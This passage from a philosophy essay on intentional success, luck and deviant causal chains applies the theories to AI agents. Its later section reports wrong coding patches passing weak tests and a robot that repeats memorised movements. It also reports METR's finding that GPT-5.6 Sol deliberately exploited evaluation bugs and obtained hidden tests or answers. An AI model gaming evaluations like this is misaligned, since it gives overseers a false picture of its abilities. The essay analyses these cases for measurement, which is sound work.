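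As Pavese and colleagues point out, these results are compatible with the Knowledge Hypothesis. Andy knows how to make a free throw, and Suzy knows how to lock a door. So Vekony and colleagues provide evidence against requiring knowledge of what one is doing, but not against requiring knowledge of the means. Their experiments also differ from the clock study in the source of the agents' ignorance. Andy gets no feedback, so he doesn't know that he has scored, but his success is due to his skill. Silvia's clock has stopped, which is why she doesn't know that it is four o'clock and also why her success is lucky. People readily call Andy's success intentional but are divided about Silvia's, as we would expect if they care more about luck in the success than about ignorance itself.

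### Deviant routes and bad intentions

Other researchers have asked people directly about successes that come about in unplanned ways. Pavese and colleagues cite Quillien and Tamsin German, who propose that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that it depended causally on how much the agent wanted it. When the outcome results from a deviant causal chain, people are less inclined to say that the agent's desire caused it or that it was intentional. This fits the common philosophical verdict on the pigs, and the proposal does not involve knowledge.

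But whether people judge a deviant success intentional also depends on whether the agent did something wrong. Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015), in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, discuss a gunman whose hand slips as he shoots at a target, but whose bullet ricochets off a rock and hits it. In cases like this, people judge an immoral action more intentional than a morally neutral one. The same happens with side effects. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, cite experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people judged an environmental harm intentional when it was a side effect, but not an environmental benefit.

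Vekony and colleagues describe a variation by Alessandro Lanteri in which a chief executive launches a product without knowing how it will affect the environment. Fifty-eight per cent of participants said he harmed the environment intentionally when the product turned out to do harm, but only 7 per cent said he helped it intentionally when the product turned out to do good. Lanteri did not ask whether participants thought the executive knew what would happen, so his results do not show that people think one can intentionally do harm without knowing it. They do show that the outcome can strongly affect the answers.

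A survey about the marksman would therefore be hard to interpret, because people who said he killed his victim intentionally might be responding to his murderous intention rather than to how the death came about. Butler's puzzle about the revolver and the die raised the same difficulty. A better test would use a harmless aim, such as Ann's attempt to give Harry a blue slip.

### What lay judgments can settle

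If a philosopher rejects the Knowledge Hypothesis on the grounds that people obviously act intentionally on luckily true beliefs, the experiments on ordinary judgments are a good reply, since many people don't find this obvious. The experiments are less useful for finding out which theory is true, because people can agree that a success was not intentional while disagreeing about why, or without having a reason in mind.

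Results can also depend on the particular stories. An earlier experiment by Turri and others found no evidence that people attributed knowledge differently in a Gettier-style case involving a counterfeit object and a matching case without the luck. *Registered Replication Report* (2024), a much larger study by Hall and colleagues with three stories and 4,724 participants in 19 geopolitical regions, did find evidence that people distinguish such cases. This supports the assumption that ordinary people notice the luck in Gettier cases. But the study tested judgments about knowledge, so it does not show whether the results on intentional action would hold up outside the United States.

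Vekony and colleagues think their results count against the knowledge thesis but do not refute it. They argue that philosophers who stray too far from the ordinary concept of intentional action may be changing the subject. That is a reasonable worry about someone who claims to be analysing that concept, but it applies less to Shepherd, who is openly willing to depart from ordinary usage and would not have to give up his account if most people disagreed with him about Mike's dice.

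## Dependable detours and fragile normal routes

The marksman causes the death by a route he did not plan, and that route hardly ever leads to a death. Either fact might explain why he does not kill intentionally. To tell which one matters, we need cases with only one of them, such as an unplanned route that nearly always works or an ordinary route that could easily have failed.

### Two pranksters and a tree

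In 2015, Lisa Miracchi gave an example, called Double Trouble, of an unplanned but dependable route to true belief. Fred goes on a month-long trip and sends George news of it every day, which George passes on to Creola. Fred tricks George by telling him the complete opposite of what happens on the trip. George decides to trick Creola by telling her the complete opposite of what Fred tells him. The two lies reliably cancel out, so Creola always hears the truth, and she believes it just as she would believe any friend.

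Miracchi adds that Creola's competence helps to explain why her beliefs are true. If she had not trusted George in the ordinary way, she would have noticed subtle signs in his voice and eyes that he was lying, and come to believe something false. Still, we are supposed to judge that Creola does not know what happened on the trip. Miracchi calls this a systematic Gettier case. As in Gettier's examples, something happens that would usually make the belief false, and something else corrects for it, but here the correction happens regularly.

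Shepherd gives a parallel example about action, The Shot, based on one of Sosa's. Robin, an accomplished archer, plays a game with his friend John in which John tells him of a target and Robin hits it. This time the arrow has to curve around a bend to a target Robin can't see. He doesn't know that a strange wind swirls there. The wind pushes his arrow off course, but its tail grazes a tree, which puts it back on course to hit the target. In these circumstances, shots like Robin's reliably reach the target this way.

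Sosa denies that a wind-aided shot of this kind is apt. The archer's competence helps to explain the hit, but Sosa thinks we can see intuitively that the hit does not manifest that competence. He compares the hit to the shattering of a falling glass by a zapper. In his version, the zapper's ray could shatter even an iron dumbbell.

The comparison with the glass does not fit Robin well. The ray would have broken anything, so the glass's fragility made no difference. But the wind and the tree would not have brought every arrow to the target, and Robin could have missed if he had wanted to. Sosa also describes his archer's gusts as lucky, whereas the wind and the tree in The Shot always have the same effect. So one could accept Sosa's verdict on his own archer and still think that Robin hits the target intentionally.

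Shepherd thinks Robin does act intentionally, and that our intuition to the contrary is mistaken. On his view, we are told that the process is reliable but imagine an unreliable one, in which the wind could easily have swirled another way or Fred could easily have slipped and told George the truth. According to Shepherd, if the process is reliable in the relevant circumstances, it involves no luck and Robin acts intentionally. If it isn't, luck stops the hit from being intentional, as his account predicts. As with Mike's dice, he doesn't think it matters that Robin is unaware of part of the process and can't intervene in it.

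Shepherd seems right that two errors can cancel out harmlessly. In a simple periscope, one mirror reverses the image and a second reverses it back. A child who doesn't know about the mirrors can look through it and know that there is a ship outside. One reason not to say the same about Creola is that we don't expect pranksters to be as dependable as mirrors.

However, his argument assumes that a sufficiently reliable route cannot be deviant. Susie's case is a reason to doubt this. Her tapping annoys Joe every evening, yet we can judge that she does not annoy him intentionally without imagining that the tapping might fail. Shepherd's explanation of our intuition about Robin therefore does not work for Susie.

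### Helpers who never fail

A success can be even more dependable than Susie's and still seem defective. In *Modal Virtue Epistemology*, Beddor and Pavese discuss Marie, who is terrible at basketball but whose guardian angel makes sure that every shot she attempts goes in, so her shots always succeed without being skilful.

In Pritchard's example about belief, Temp reads the temperature from a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. A hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true, and he has no reason to suspect a problem, but he doesn't seem to know the temperature. Peet and Pitcovski, in *Normal Knowledge*, conclude that a belief can be deviant without being lucky, and they require knowledge to be neither. They think Temp's beliefs are deviant because the room's temperature changes to fit them, when they should be sensitive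 to it.

This diagnosis does not carry over to action, because an intention is supposed to change the world to fit it. If a helper makes the world match Marie's intention, the match at least goes in the right direction. The problem with her success is better explained by the fact that it does not matter how she throws, since the angel would make even her worst attempt go in. The wind and the tree would not make Robin's worst shot succeed.

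Peet and Pitcovski also describe a dependable arrangement that seems harmless even though the person it benefits doesn't know about it. Mark believes that he has a brain tumour because his doctor, Alex, told him so after a routine test. The test happens to be useless for brains with Mark's unusual structure, so his belief is true by luck. Alex later confirms the tumour with a test that is reliable for every kind of brain. She doesn't tell Mark about this, but she would have told him if he did not have a tumour. Peet and Pitcovski hold that Mark now knows that he has a tumour, although he has learned nothing new.

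Mark's only reason for his belief is still the useless test's result, but if they are right, a person does not have to be aware of everything that makes her belief dependable. In their view, Mark differs from Temp because ordinary medical practice would correct him if he were wrong, while Temp depends on a very unusual arrangement of a kind that people can normally rule out. The pranksters are more like Temp's helper than like Mark's doctor. This suggests that a dependable detour is harmless only if it is part of how things normally work, not just how they work in one odd place.

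### The one open target

Fielding, the archer who happens to pick the only target without a force field, has the opposite problem. His arrow takes the ordinary route, but he could easily have failed.

Pritchard distinguishes two kinds of luck that help explain the difference between Fielding and Sosa's archer. Intervening luck comes between what someone does and her success, as when a second gust blows an arrow back on course. With environmental luck, nothing interferes with what the person does, but she could easily have failed in her surroundings. Smith's belief about the ten coins is true by intervening luck. Henry, who looks at the one real barn among many fakes, has a true belief by environmental luck.

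Pritchard holds that only intervening luck prevents a success from being an achievement. He therefore counts both Fielding's hit and Henry's true belief as achievements, though he denies that Henry knows he sees a barn. Sosa also accepts that a success can be apt even when the person could easily have failed.

Sosa defends this with an example about a company's support line. You call with a question and happen to reach one of its many reliable operators, though you could have reached the one disgruntled employee who gives misleading answers. Sosa thinks you can still come to know the answer. Beddor and Pavese reply that we use "knows the answer" loosely, since we might say that John knows the best route to Boston even if he learned it from an unreliable source. The example also seems easier than Henry's because nearly all the operators are reliable, whereas nearly all the barns are fakes.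 But Beddor and Pavese acknowledge that experiments with non-philosophers do not support the usual verdict on Henry the way they support the view that people do not know their lottery tickets will lose.

Pritchard and Turri disagree about Henry but agree that Fielding's hit is an achievement, so the dispute over fake barns need not affect our view of intentional success. But Fielding is a problem for theories on which skill depends on success across similar situations. Beddor and Pavese hold that a performance is skilful if it would succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations, and that a belief is knowledge if it would be true in all of them. They acknowledge that Fielding appears to be a counterexample, since he would have hit a force field in most of the situations where he shot at a target.

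Beddor and Pavese have a good answer to a similar case about belief. Russell looks at a working clock at three o'clock and forms a true belief about the time. Unknown to him, a demon wants him to believe it is three and would have set the hands to three if he had looked a minute earlier or later. They count only situations at least as normal for the task as the actual one. Situations in which a demon moves the hands are less normal, so they don't count against Russell, and he knows the time.

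One could say the same about Fielding, since force fields are not a normal part of archery. But Beddor and Pavese also want to deny that Henry knows, and they argue that once he is in a county full of fakes, looking at a fake is no less normal than looking at a real barn. By the same reasoning, once Fielding is on a range full of force fields, shooting at a protected target is no less normal than shooting at the open one. His hit would then not be skilful, because nearly all the targets are protected.

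It seems simpler to consider only the target Fielding chose. He intends to hit that one, and he would nearly always succeed if he shot at it repeatedly. He was lucky in his choice, but he had already made it when he took aim.

The table compares the verdicts of the different positions. "Knowledge views" means versions strict enough to exclude the marksman's killing.

| | Dependable route | Route that could easily have failed |
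|---|---|---|
| Normal route | An ordinary good shot: intentional on every view | Fielding's hit: intentional for Sosa and on Ward's test; intentional for Shepherd if we hold the chosen target fixed; intentional on knowledge views only if cases like Henry's can be knowledge |
| Detour | Robin's hit: intentional for Shepherd; not intentional for Sosa, as Shepherd reads him; depends on the choice of disposition on Ward's test; not intentional on knowledge views if Creola lacks knowledge | The marksman and the pigs: not intentional for Sosa or on knowledge views; not intentional for Shepherd or on Ward's test if we consider a wide enough range of circumstances |

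### Pigs that nearly always come

The pigs can also be made dependable. Suppose that a nervous herd feeds above a path in a valley, and any shot sends the pigs down the path 95 times in 100, trampling anyone on it. Martin, who knows nothing about the pigs, shoots at a man on the path. From this distance he hits his target 60 times in 100. He misses, and the pigs trample the man to death.

Martin was very likely to succeed, since about 98 of 100 such shots would lead to the man's death. About 60 would kill him directly, and the pigs, which are more dependable than Martin's aim, would kill him after 38 of the 40 misses. If unreliability were the only thing that kept the marksman's killing from being intentional, Martin's killing should be intentional. Shepherd seems committed to saying that it is, if we treat the valley as part of the circumstances. But Martin's killing seems no more intentional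 than the marksman's. Sosa can explain this by saying that the death does not manifest Martin's marksmanship, since a child firing a blank would have had the same effect on the pigs.

Nora grew up in the valley and knows how the pigs react to a gunshot. She sees her enemy on the path and fires into the air so that the pigs will trample him, and they do. She kills him intentionally, just as someone does who sets his dogs on an intruder. The stampede is as dependable for her as it was for Martin, but in her case it is not a detour, because she planned it. The difference between them must therefore lie in what they have in mind, not in how often the pigs take the path.

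Nora knows about the pigs, but it isn't clear that she has to know about them to kill intentionally. Suppose she had read about them in a guidebook that was full of invented stories and was right about this herd only by coincidence. If Charlie can change a bulb intentionally by following instructions that are right by accident, Nora could kill intentionally by following this guidebook. Her counting on the pigs seems to be what matters. If she aimed at the man, counted on the pigs only as a backup, and missed, she would still have killed him intentionally.

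Relying on a route is not enough to make success intentional if the route hardly ever works. Suppose a farmer fires into the air hoping to scare his pigs into their pen. He knows this works only once in a thousand times, and this time it does. The pigs did what he planned, but he seems to have penned them no more intentionally than Cindy won the fair lottery.

### Which circumstances count

Shepherd could exclude Martin's killing by letting the herd's position and behaviour vary, as he can with the marksman's. But the same change would count against Nora, since a shot into the air rarely kills anyone in other places. Martin and Nora are in the same valley with the same pigs, so a theory that measures reliability over circumstances that depend only on the place will give the wrong verdict on one of them.

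Shepherd acknowledges that whether Robin's route is reliable depends on which set of circumstances we select. He thinks Sosa is not explicit enough about this, because Sosa writes as if an archer could have a skill apart from any circumstances. For Shepherd, an archer's skill is a tendency to succeed in some set of circumstances, so we have to specify the set before we can say whether she has the skill.

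*Knowing Full Well from Testimony?* (2019) makes a similar criticism of Sosa. It discusses people who seem to learn something from what others tell them, although their beliefs are not safe. On Sosa's theory, whether such a belief is apt depends on which circumstances we count it as formed in. The theory gives us no way to choose them, so we have to rely on a prior sense of whether the person knows. Anyone who leaves the pigs out of Martin's circumstances because he obviously did not kill intentionally has the same problem.

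Beddor and Pavese choose the normal conditions for a task by asking which conditions we would consider fair for performing and assessing it. These are not the same as favourable conditions, which would include Marie's angel, or common ones. Even if most athletes had guardian angels, Marie's shots would still not be skilful.

This works well for basketball but less well for intentional action in general. As Beddor and Pavese mention, a result with an exceptionally strong tailwind may not count as a record in athletics. But a sprinter who wins with such a tailwind can still win intentionally. And many intentional actions, such as turning on a light or killing someone, are not contests that could be fair or unfair.

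Their account also considers how often an agent would succeed rather than how she succeeded this time. They say the archer with the two gusts is, in one sense, less skilful than an archer who hits the target in still air, because he would have missed if only the first gust had come. But situations at least as normal as his include all those without wind, in which he would usually hit the target. His overall success rate depends on how many situations of each kind we count.

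Another way to choose would be to hold fixed whatever the agent relies on and let other things vary. Nora relies on the pigs, so we hold them fixed, and her shot nearly always kills. Martin doesn't rely on them, so we let them vary, and deaths like the one he caused become rare. Fielding relies on the target he picked, so we hold it fixed. Susie relies on Joe disliking smoke, which he doesn't, and not on her tapping, so we let the tapping vary, and she often fails to annoy him.

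The verdict on Robin would depend on whether he has practised this shot before, which Shepherd's story leaves out. If he learned it by practising around the same bend, his skill has adjusted to the wind and the tree, and his hit is intentional. He relies on them without knowing it, as ball players rely on eye movements they are unaware of. But if he has never shot there before, he isn't relying on the wind or the tree, and it is a coincidence that they cancel out, even though they would do so again tomorrow. People who disagree about The Shot may be imagining different histories for Robin.

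This rule is only as clear as the idea of relying on something. Relying on something does not have to mean knowing about it, since people can rely on things they have never thought about or have true beliefs about only by luck. But the rule leaves the case of Gibbons's bomber, Bobby, as open as Ward's test did, because it is unclear whether he relies on the remote control working as its makers intended or on whatever connects the button to the bomb.

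## When an AI agent succeeds through an environment quirk

Developers who test AI agents face a practical version of the marksman's case. An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, for example by editing code, playing a game or moving a robot's arm. Developers usually compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. An environment quirk is a feature of the task environment that lets an agent get credit for a task without doing it in the way the task's designers meant to test.

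When an AI agent succeeds through an environment quirk, its relation to the quirk can vary, though people tend to discuss these successes together. Sometimes the agent's method fails, and a quirk it knows nothing about makes the task count as done. Sometimes the agent has learned a method that works only because of a stable quirk, which it doesn't represent. And sometimes it finds the quirk and uses it on purpose. Describing these agents as having beliefs and aims is convenient, though philosophers dispute whether they literally have them.

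### A wrong repair that passes its tests

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from real software projects. An agent reads a description of a problem and writes a patch, a change to the code meant to fix it. The task counts as done if the patched program passes a set of tests.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a wrong patch that passed. A user of SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, had reported that it rejected an ordinary point in the plane as having imaginary coordinates. This happened because the check for imaginary numbers gave a positive result for every number when a setting called "evaluate" was off. A tool called CodeStory changed the program to skip the check whenever the setting was off. This removed the error, but the program would then also accept points that had imaginary coordinates.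 No test tried such a point, so the patch passed.

Whether this resembles the pigs case depends on what the tool was aiming at. If it was aiming at a correct repair, it failed and the benchmark wrongly recorded a success, whereas the marksman's victim does die. If it was aiming to pass the tests, and expected to pass because it believed its patch was correct, its expectation came true only because nobody had written a test for imaginary coordinates. Smith was in the same position when his false belief about Jones led him to a true one about the coins.

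A game gives a cleaner example, because the agent achieves its aim however we describe it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes how Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 played a game called ka59. Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions, but in its written reasoning it wrongly treated a click as a way to teleport the character it was controlling. ARC Prize calls the win "a coincidence between a misread primitive and a forgiving level". On the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing objects, Opus decided that it had to click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

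Opus resembles Susie in being wrong about how its own action produced the result. Her tapping would annoy Joe again the next evening, though, while Opus's theory failed as soon as the level changed. (The best models have since improved a great deal at these games. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent on the benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize found that Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules.)

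There is better evidence about how often wrong patches pass. Wang and colleagues studied three tools on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. Of the patches that had passed the benchmark, 7.8 per cent failed when they ran all the tests written by the projects' developers. They also used a language model to write tests that would expose differences in behaviour between a patch and the developers' own repair, and found differences in 29.6 per cent of the passing patches. A difference need not be an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6 per cent of them certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11 per cent of all passing patches were wrong. The tools are now old, so the figure may not hold for current agents.

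In July 2026 OpenAI audited a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The flaw that let the SymPy patch through falls under the audit's category of "low-coverage tests", which check so little that incomplete fixes can pass. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task, and they chose this label more often than any other for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, or about 69. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, put the figure at 4.1 per cent, or about 30 tasks.

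A wrong patch could pass on these tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many did, so we can't tell from the audit how much of the 80.3 per cent came from this kind of luck. The audit also found flaws that lower the scores, such as tests that reject correct patches for ignoring details that weren't in the instructions.

### A robot that repeats its movements

LIBERO is the usual benchmark for vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and control a robot. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested existing models after changing the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings, and found that their success rate fell from over 90 per cent to 0.0 per cent. The models kept making grasping movements after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and they did the same thing as before when the instruction was gibberish. When *LIBERO-Plus*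 (2025) changed the instruction to name a different target, the robot still carried out the original action on the original object in nearly every trial.

LIBERO's standard tests reuse the layouts and tasks from training, so movements that worked in training work again in the test. This quirk lets a model do well by repeating those movements, with little use of the scene or the instruction.

*RageVLA* (2026) supports this explanation by separating the kinds of change. Strong models collapse when the objects move or the task changes, but hold up when only the objects' appearance or the instruction's wording changes, because the old movements still work. An average over all the changes can therefore look respectable. OpenVLA, for example, scored 0.52 overall although it solved none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks. *RageVLA* also presents a new model that receives accurate object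 positions. When its developers altered the positions they gave it, its behaviour changed even in LIBERO's original layouts. This kind of evidence would show that a robot responds to where objects are, though here it comes from the people who built the model.

Someone who repeats memorised movements can still be competent. Many people remember their bank card code only as a pattern of finger movements. They would get it wrong on a keypad with the digits rearranged, but they still enter it intentionally and are good at it. Their skill relies on the keypad's stable layout, whether or not they have ever thought about it.

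The robot differs from them in how it responds to instructions. Someone who typed her own code whenever anyone asked her to type a number would not be good at typing the numbers people asked for, even if they usually asked for her code. Similarly, the robot is competent at moving a certain object from a certain place, which in the standard scenes looks like the ability to pick up whatever the instruction names. No single success looks odd, because the gripper closes on the object normally. The problem appears only when someone changes the scene or the request.

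### An agent that exploits a flaw on purpose

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found more attempted cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as improving one's results by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or by using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In some cases the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

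METR also observed the model reasoning a good deal about the evaluation environment, which suggests at least some of the exploits were deliberate. If they were, the model resembles Nora, who fires into the air because she knows what the pigs will do. It would have made the task count as done by the route it planned, so there would have been no deviance. But METR had not asked it to make tasks count as done by any available route. A student who steals the answers to an algebra exam gets her high mark intentionally, and may be a skilful thief, but the mark isn't evidence that she can do algebra.

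This leaves METR with the problem of how to score the stolen answers. It tried three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

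Counting the attempts as failures measures how often the model succeeds without breaking the rules. It may understate what the model could do, because a model that exploited a flaw in a task might have been able to solve that task properly. Counting them as successes measures what the model achieves in an environment with those flaws, and the figure would change if METR repaired them. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

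METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of the best other models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so even the rate of cheating depends on more than the model.

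The wording of the instructions can also affect whether the agent did the assigned task or a different one. If the instructions are only to make the tests pass, an agent that does so in a surprising way has done the assigned task, even if its designers learn little from it.

### What the theories imply

Each theory of intentional success gives a verdict on these cases if we assume that the agents have beliefs and intentions.

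| Requirement | Opus clears a level on a wrong theory | Robot repeats learned movements | Agent exploits a flaw on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the means | Not intentional, since it was wrong about what a click does | Met only if knowing a movement that works here is enough | Met for getting the task counted as done |
| Knowledge of what one is doing | Not intentional on strict versions, since any belief that it was clearing the level was true by luck | Met at most for a particular movement, not for following the instruction | Met if it had good reason to expect the exploit to work |
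| A reliable route under control | Met on Shepherd's account if only this level counts, not if other levels do | Met in the standard scenes, not in changed ones | Met if the exploit works often enough |
| Manifested competence | Not competence at the game as a whole | Competence at particular movements | Competence at finding and using flaws |

Under all these theories, the deliberate exploit is an intentional success at something, provided that the exploit was dependable and the agent knew what it was doing. None implies that the agent did the task METR set. The result is a poor guide to the agent's ability at software tasks because the agent did something else, and we don't need a theory of deviance to explain that.

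The theories have more trouble with the robot. As with the dependable pigs, its route reliably leads to success in one setting, so the verdict depends on whether we count other settings. If we hold fixed whatever an agent relies on, the robot's success at moving the object is as good as the success of someone who enters her bank code by habit. But the robot would have made the same movement whatever the instruction said, so it obeyed the instruction by luck, or at least deserves no credit for obeying it.

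Opus's success could also be an example for Piller, who denies that an action can be the agent's own and yet have the flaw in Smith's belief. Nothing like a gust or a dog interfered between the clicks and the result, so he could accept that Opus cleared the level itself. He could then say that its false belief about clicking makes the success inferior, as he says of the man who was wrong about where to watch football. This description seems reasonable, and it makes the fault one of knowledge. Sosa could answer that the false belief matters because it shows that Opus lacked the relevant competence, which also fits what happened.

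### Credit without intentions

If AI agents have no intentions, none of their successes are intentional, and theories that define intentional success don't apply to them. Sosa's idea of competence can still apply, because a thing can manifest a disposition without having a mind. He is willing to credit even a sharp knife in this way. When the knife slices through a rope, the cut manifests the knife's sharpness. If the rope was so rotten that it fell apart at a touch, the knife parted it without manifesting that sharpness. Similarly, we can ask whether a patch passed because of the tool's ability to repair programs without deciding whether the tool wanted anything.

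But we also use intentions to decide which standard of success to apply. A person who wants to hit a target has succeeded if she hits it, and we then ask whether her skill explains the hit. A knife has no wants, but people make knives to cut, so cutting is the obvious standard. With an AI agent there may be several standards. Its developers may have trained it to get high scores, while the user asked it to repair a program and the evaluator wants to measure its skill at repairing programs. An exploit might manifest a disposition to get high scores but do nothing to repair the program. For someone deciding whether to rely on the agent, the user's request seems the natural standard, but nothing in the agent's dispositions makes it the only one.

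Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, similarly avoid the question of agency. On their account, roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried" (their quotation marks). They describe language models as non-agents for convenience, but say their account would still work if the models turned out to be agents.

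The condition about trying helps separate the exploit from the wrong patch. An agent that spends its time looking for the answer key is not trying to solve the task, at least not in the way the test requires, so its failure to solve the task is weak evidence that it can't. CodeStory's patch was a failed attempt at the repair, which is better evidence of a limit on the agent's ability.

Lisa Miracchi, who also devised the example of the two pranksters, makes a different proposal. Her *A Competence Framework for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) is about how to build a machine that has a mind in the same sense that people and animals do. She thinks researchers should develop and connect three models. An agent model describes the intelligent behaviour they want to explain, without reducing it to computation, and lets them measure it in various contexts. A basis model describes the system's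 computations, mechanics or behaviour. A generative model describes how changes in those features make a difference to the agent. In the agent model, Miracchi uses competence to explain features such as robustness, flexibility and autonomy.

On her approach, researchers shouldn't conclude from a high score that the robot picks up the objects people name. That description belongs in an agent model, and the standard scenes cover too narrow a range of contexts to support it. Researchers would also need to know what the behaviour depends on, which *RageVLA* tested by altering the object positions. But the framework requires looking at many contexts without specifying which ones a competence must cover, so the difficulty that Shepherd and Ward face remains. Since Miracchi's subject is genuine minds, her approach also gives no reason to think that an agent that passes such tests has one.

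Kieval goes further in *Artificial achievements* (2023), arguing that the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had the essential features of an achievement, and that the achievement belonged to AlphaGo itself. He relies on Gwen Bradford's theory that an achievement is, roughly, something difficult that the agent competently causes. Bradford holds that achievements have value in themselves because they exercise distinctively human capacities. Kieval points out that if AlphaGo lacks those capacities, some achievements might have no such value.

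Go is a favourable example because its rules settle what counts as winning. A program that wins in the normal way has really won, whereas a patch can pass its tests without repairing the program. AlphaGo also had to beat a strong opponent who kept looking for its weaknesses, which is a harsher test of competence than a fixed set of scenes. So Kieval's conclusion is more plausible for AlphaGo than for a benchmark score. The condition that an achievement be difficult is harder to apply, since a task can be hard for people but easy for a program, and it isn't obvious which should matter.

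The same question has come up about science, where Duede and Friedman (2025), in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, ask when a discovery can be attributed to an AI system. Here the analogue of a weak test would be a result that looks confirmed because of an error in the experiment. Another question is how successful AI affects the value of human achievements. When Lee Sedol retired, he blamed programs like AlphaGo for his loss of interest in the game, and Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, considers several ways of making sense of his reaction. Whether people should mind being outplayed doesn't depend on whether the program deserves credit, since a player might lose heart on learning that a machine with no abilities of its own could beat him.

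### Removing the quirk

Often the simplest way to find out what a success depended on is to remove the quirk and check the result again. Suppose an agent attempts 20 programming tasks and its work passes the tests on 18. Its developers then find and fix a flaw in the tests, and now only 5 pass.

The first result shows how well the agent does in the original environment. If nothing changes, the agent will probably go on passing about nine tasks in ten, though with only 20 tasks the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent. The result doesn't show how good the agent is at repairing programs, because the flaw might account for many of the passes.

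The figure of 5 out of 20 is a better guide to that ability, with a plausible range of 11 to 47 per cent. But it too describes the agent in an environment, here one without that flaw, and the result will also depend on other features of that environment.

Harding and Sharadin explain why it is hard to isolate the model. They identify a language model with the function that takes in text split into small units and scores each possible next unit. Everything else needed to use it is a background condition, including the procedure that chooses the next unit from these scores, any hidden instructions, and any outside program that runs the model's code. A coding agent is a model combined with many such conditions, and they can matter as much as a quirk does. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup that preserved more of its earlier reasoning, and 62.7 per cent with the standard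 setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol cleared all six levels with OpenAI's own setup.

These are differences in what the model has to work with, not flaws in the scoring. The higher scores don't show that the model succeeded illegitimately, just as a runner's better time in good shoes doesn't show that she cheated. They do show that a score measures a model together with its setup, so quoting the score alone leaves out part of what was measured.

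Even with the setup fixed, the drop from 18 to 5 means different things depending on how the agent was related to the quirk.

| | 18 of 20 with the quirk | 5 of 20 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches pass weak tests | How often the agent's patches satisfy those tests | How often its patches are right, if the new tests are good |
| Robot repeats learned movements | How well it works where nothing moves | How well it copes when things move |
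| Agent exploits a flaw on purpose | How often it gets a task counted as done by any means | What it does within the rules, if the developers run it again |

The last entry depends on whether the developers get the second number by applying the repaired tests to the original 18 results or by running the agent again in the repaired environment. Rescoring the original results is enough for the wrong patches, because the agent tried to repair the programs and better tests show how often it succeeded. For an agent that exploited the flaw in 13 tasks, rescoring shows only that it didn't solve those tasks, which was already known. If the developers run it again, it might solve 12 tasks properly because it now has to try. METR's figure of 11.3 hours has the same weakness as rescoring, since counting an exploit as a failure doesn't show what the model would have done without the exploit.

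A second run can also mislead. Paul's murderous gardener would look for another way to poison the household if they switched to bottled water, and an agent intent on getting tasks counted as done might look for another flaw. Its score will stay high if it finds one, but if it spends its time looking and finds nothing, it will score worse than if it had worked on the task. So the developers have to read what the agent did as well as count its passes.

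The robot's two numbers are useful to different people. The owner of a factory where every part is always in the same place cares about the 18, since a robot that repeats its movements may be what she needs, while someone who wants help in an ordinary kitchen cares about the 5. Harding and Sharadin call a test ecologically valid when it is similar enough to the circumstances in which people will use the ability. By that standard, the factory's test is not valid for the kitchen, and vice versa.

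Removing a quirk can also introduce errors. Stricter tests may reject correct patches, as OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. If that happened in the example, some of the 13 lost successes were genuine. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes one way to avoid this. It first writes tests that cover the code a patch affects, without requiring details found only in the developers' repair, so that other correct patches can still pass. It then generates wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and adds tests to catch them.

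Failing a later level doesn't prove that an earlier success was a fluke. In the game ka59, the second level removed whatever had made the first one forgiving, and Opus failed, which fits the idea that its first success was a fluke. But the second level was also a new task. In another game, ar25, Opus cleared the first level with a correct understanding of how the pieces moved, yet made little progress on the second, where it discovered the new rule and then pursued rules that didn't exist. ARC Prize could tell the two cases apart because it compared the model's written reasoning with the actual rules of each game.

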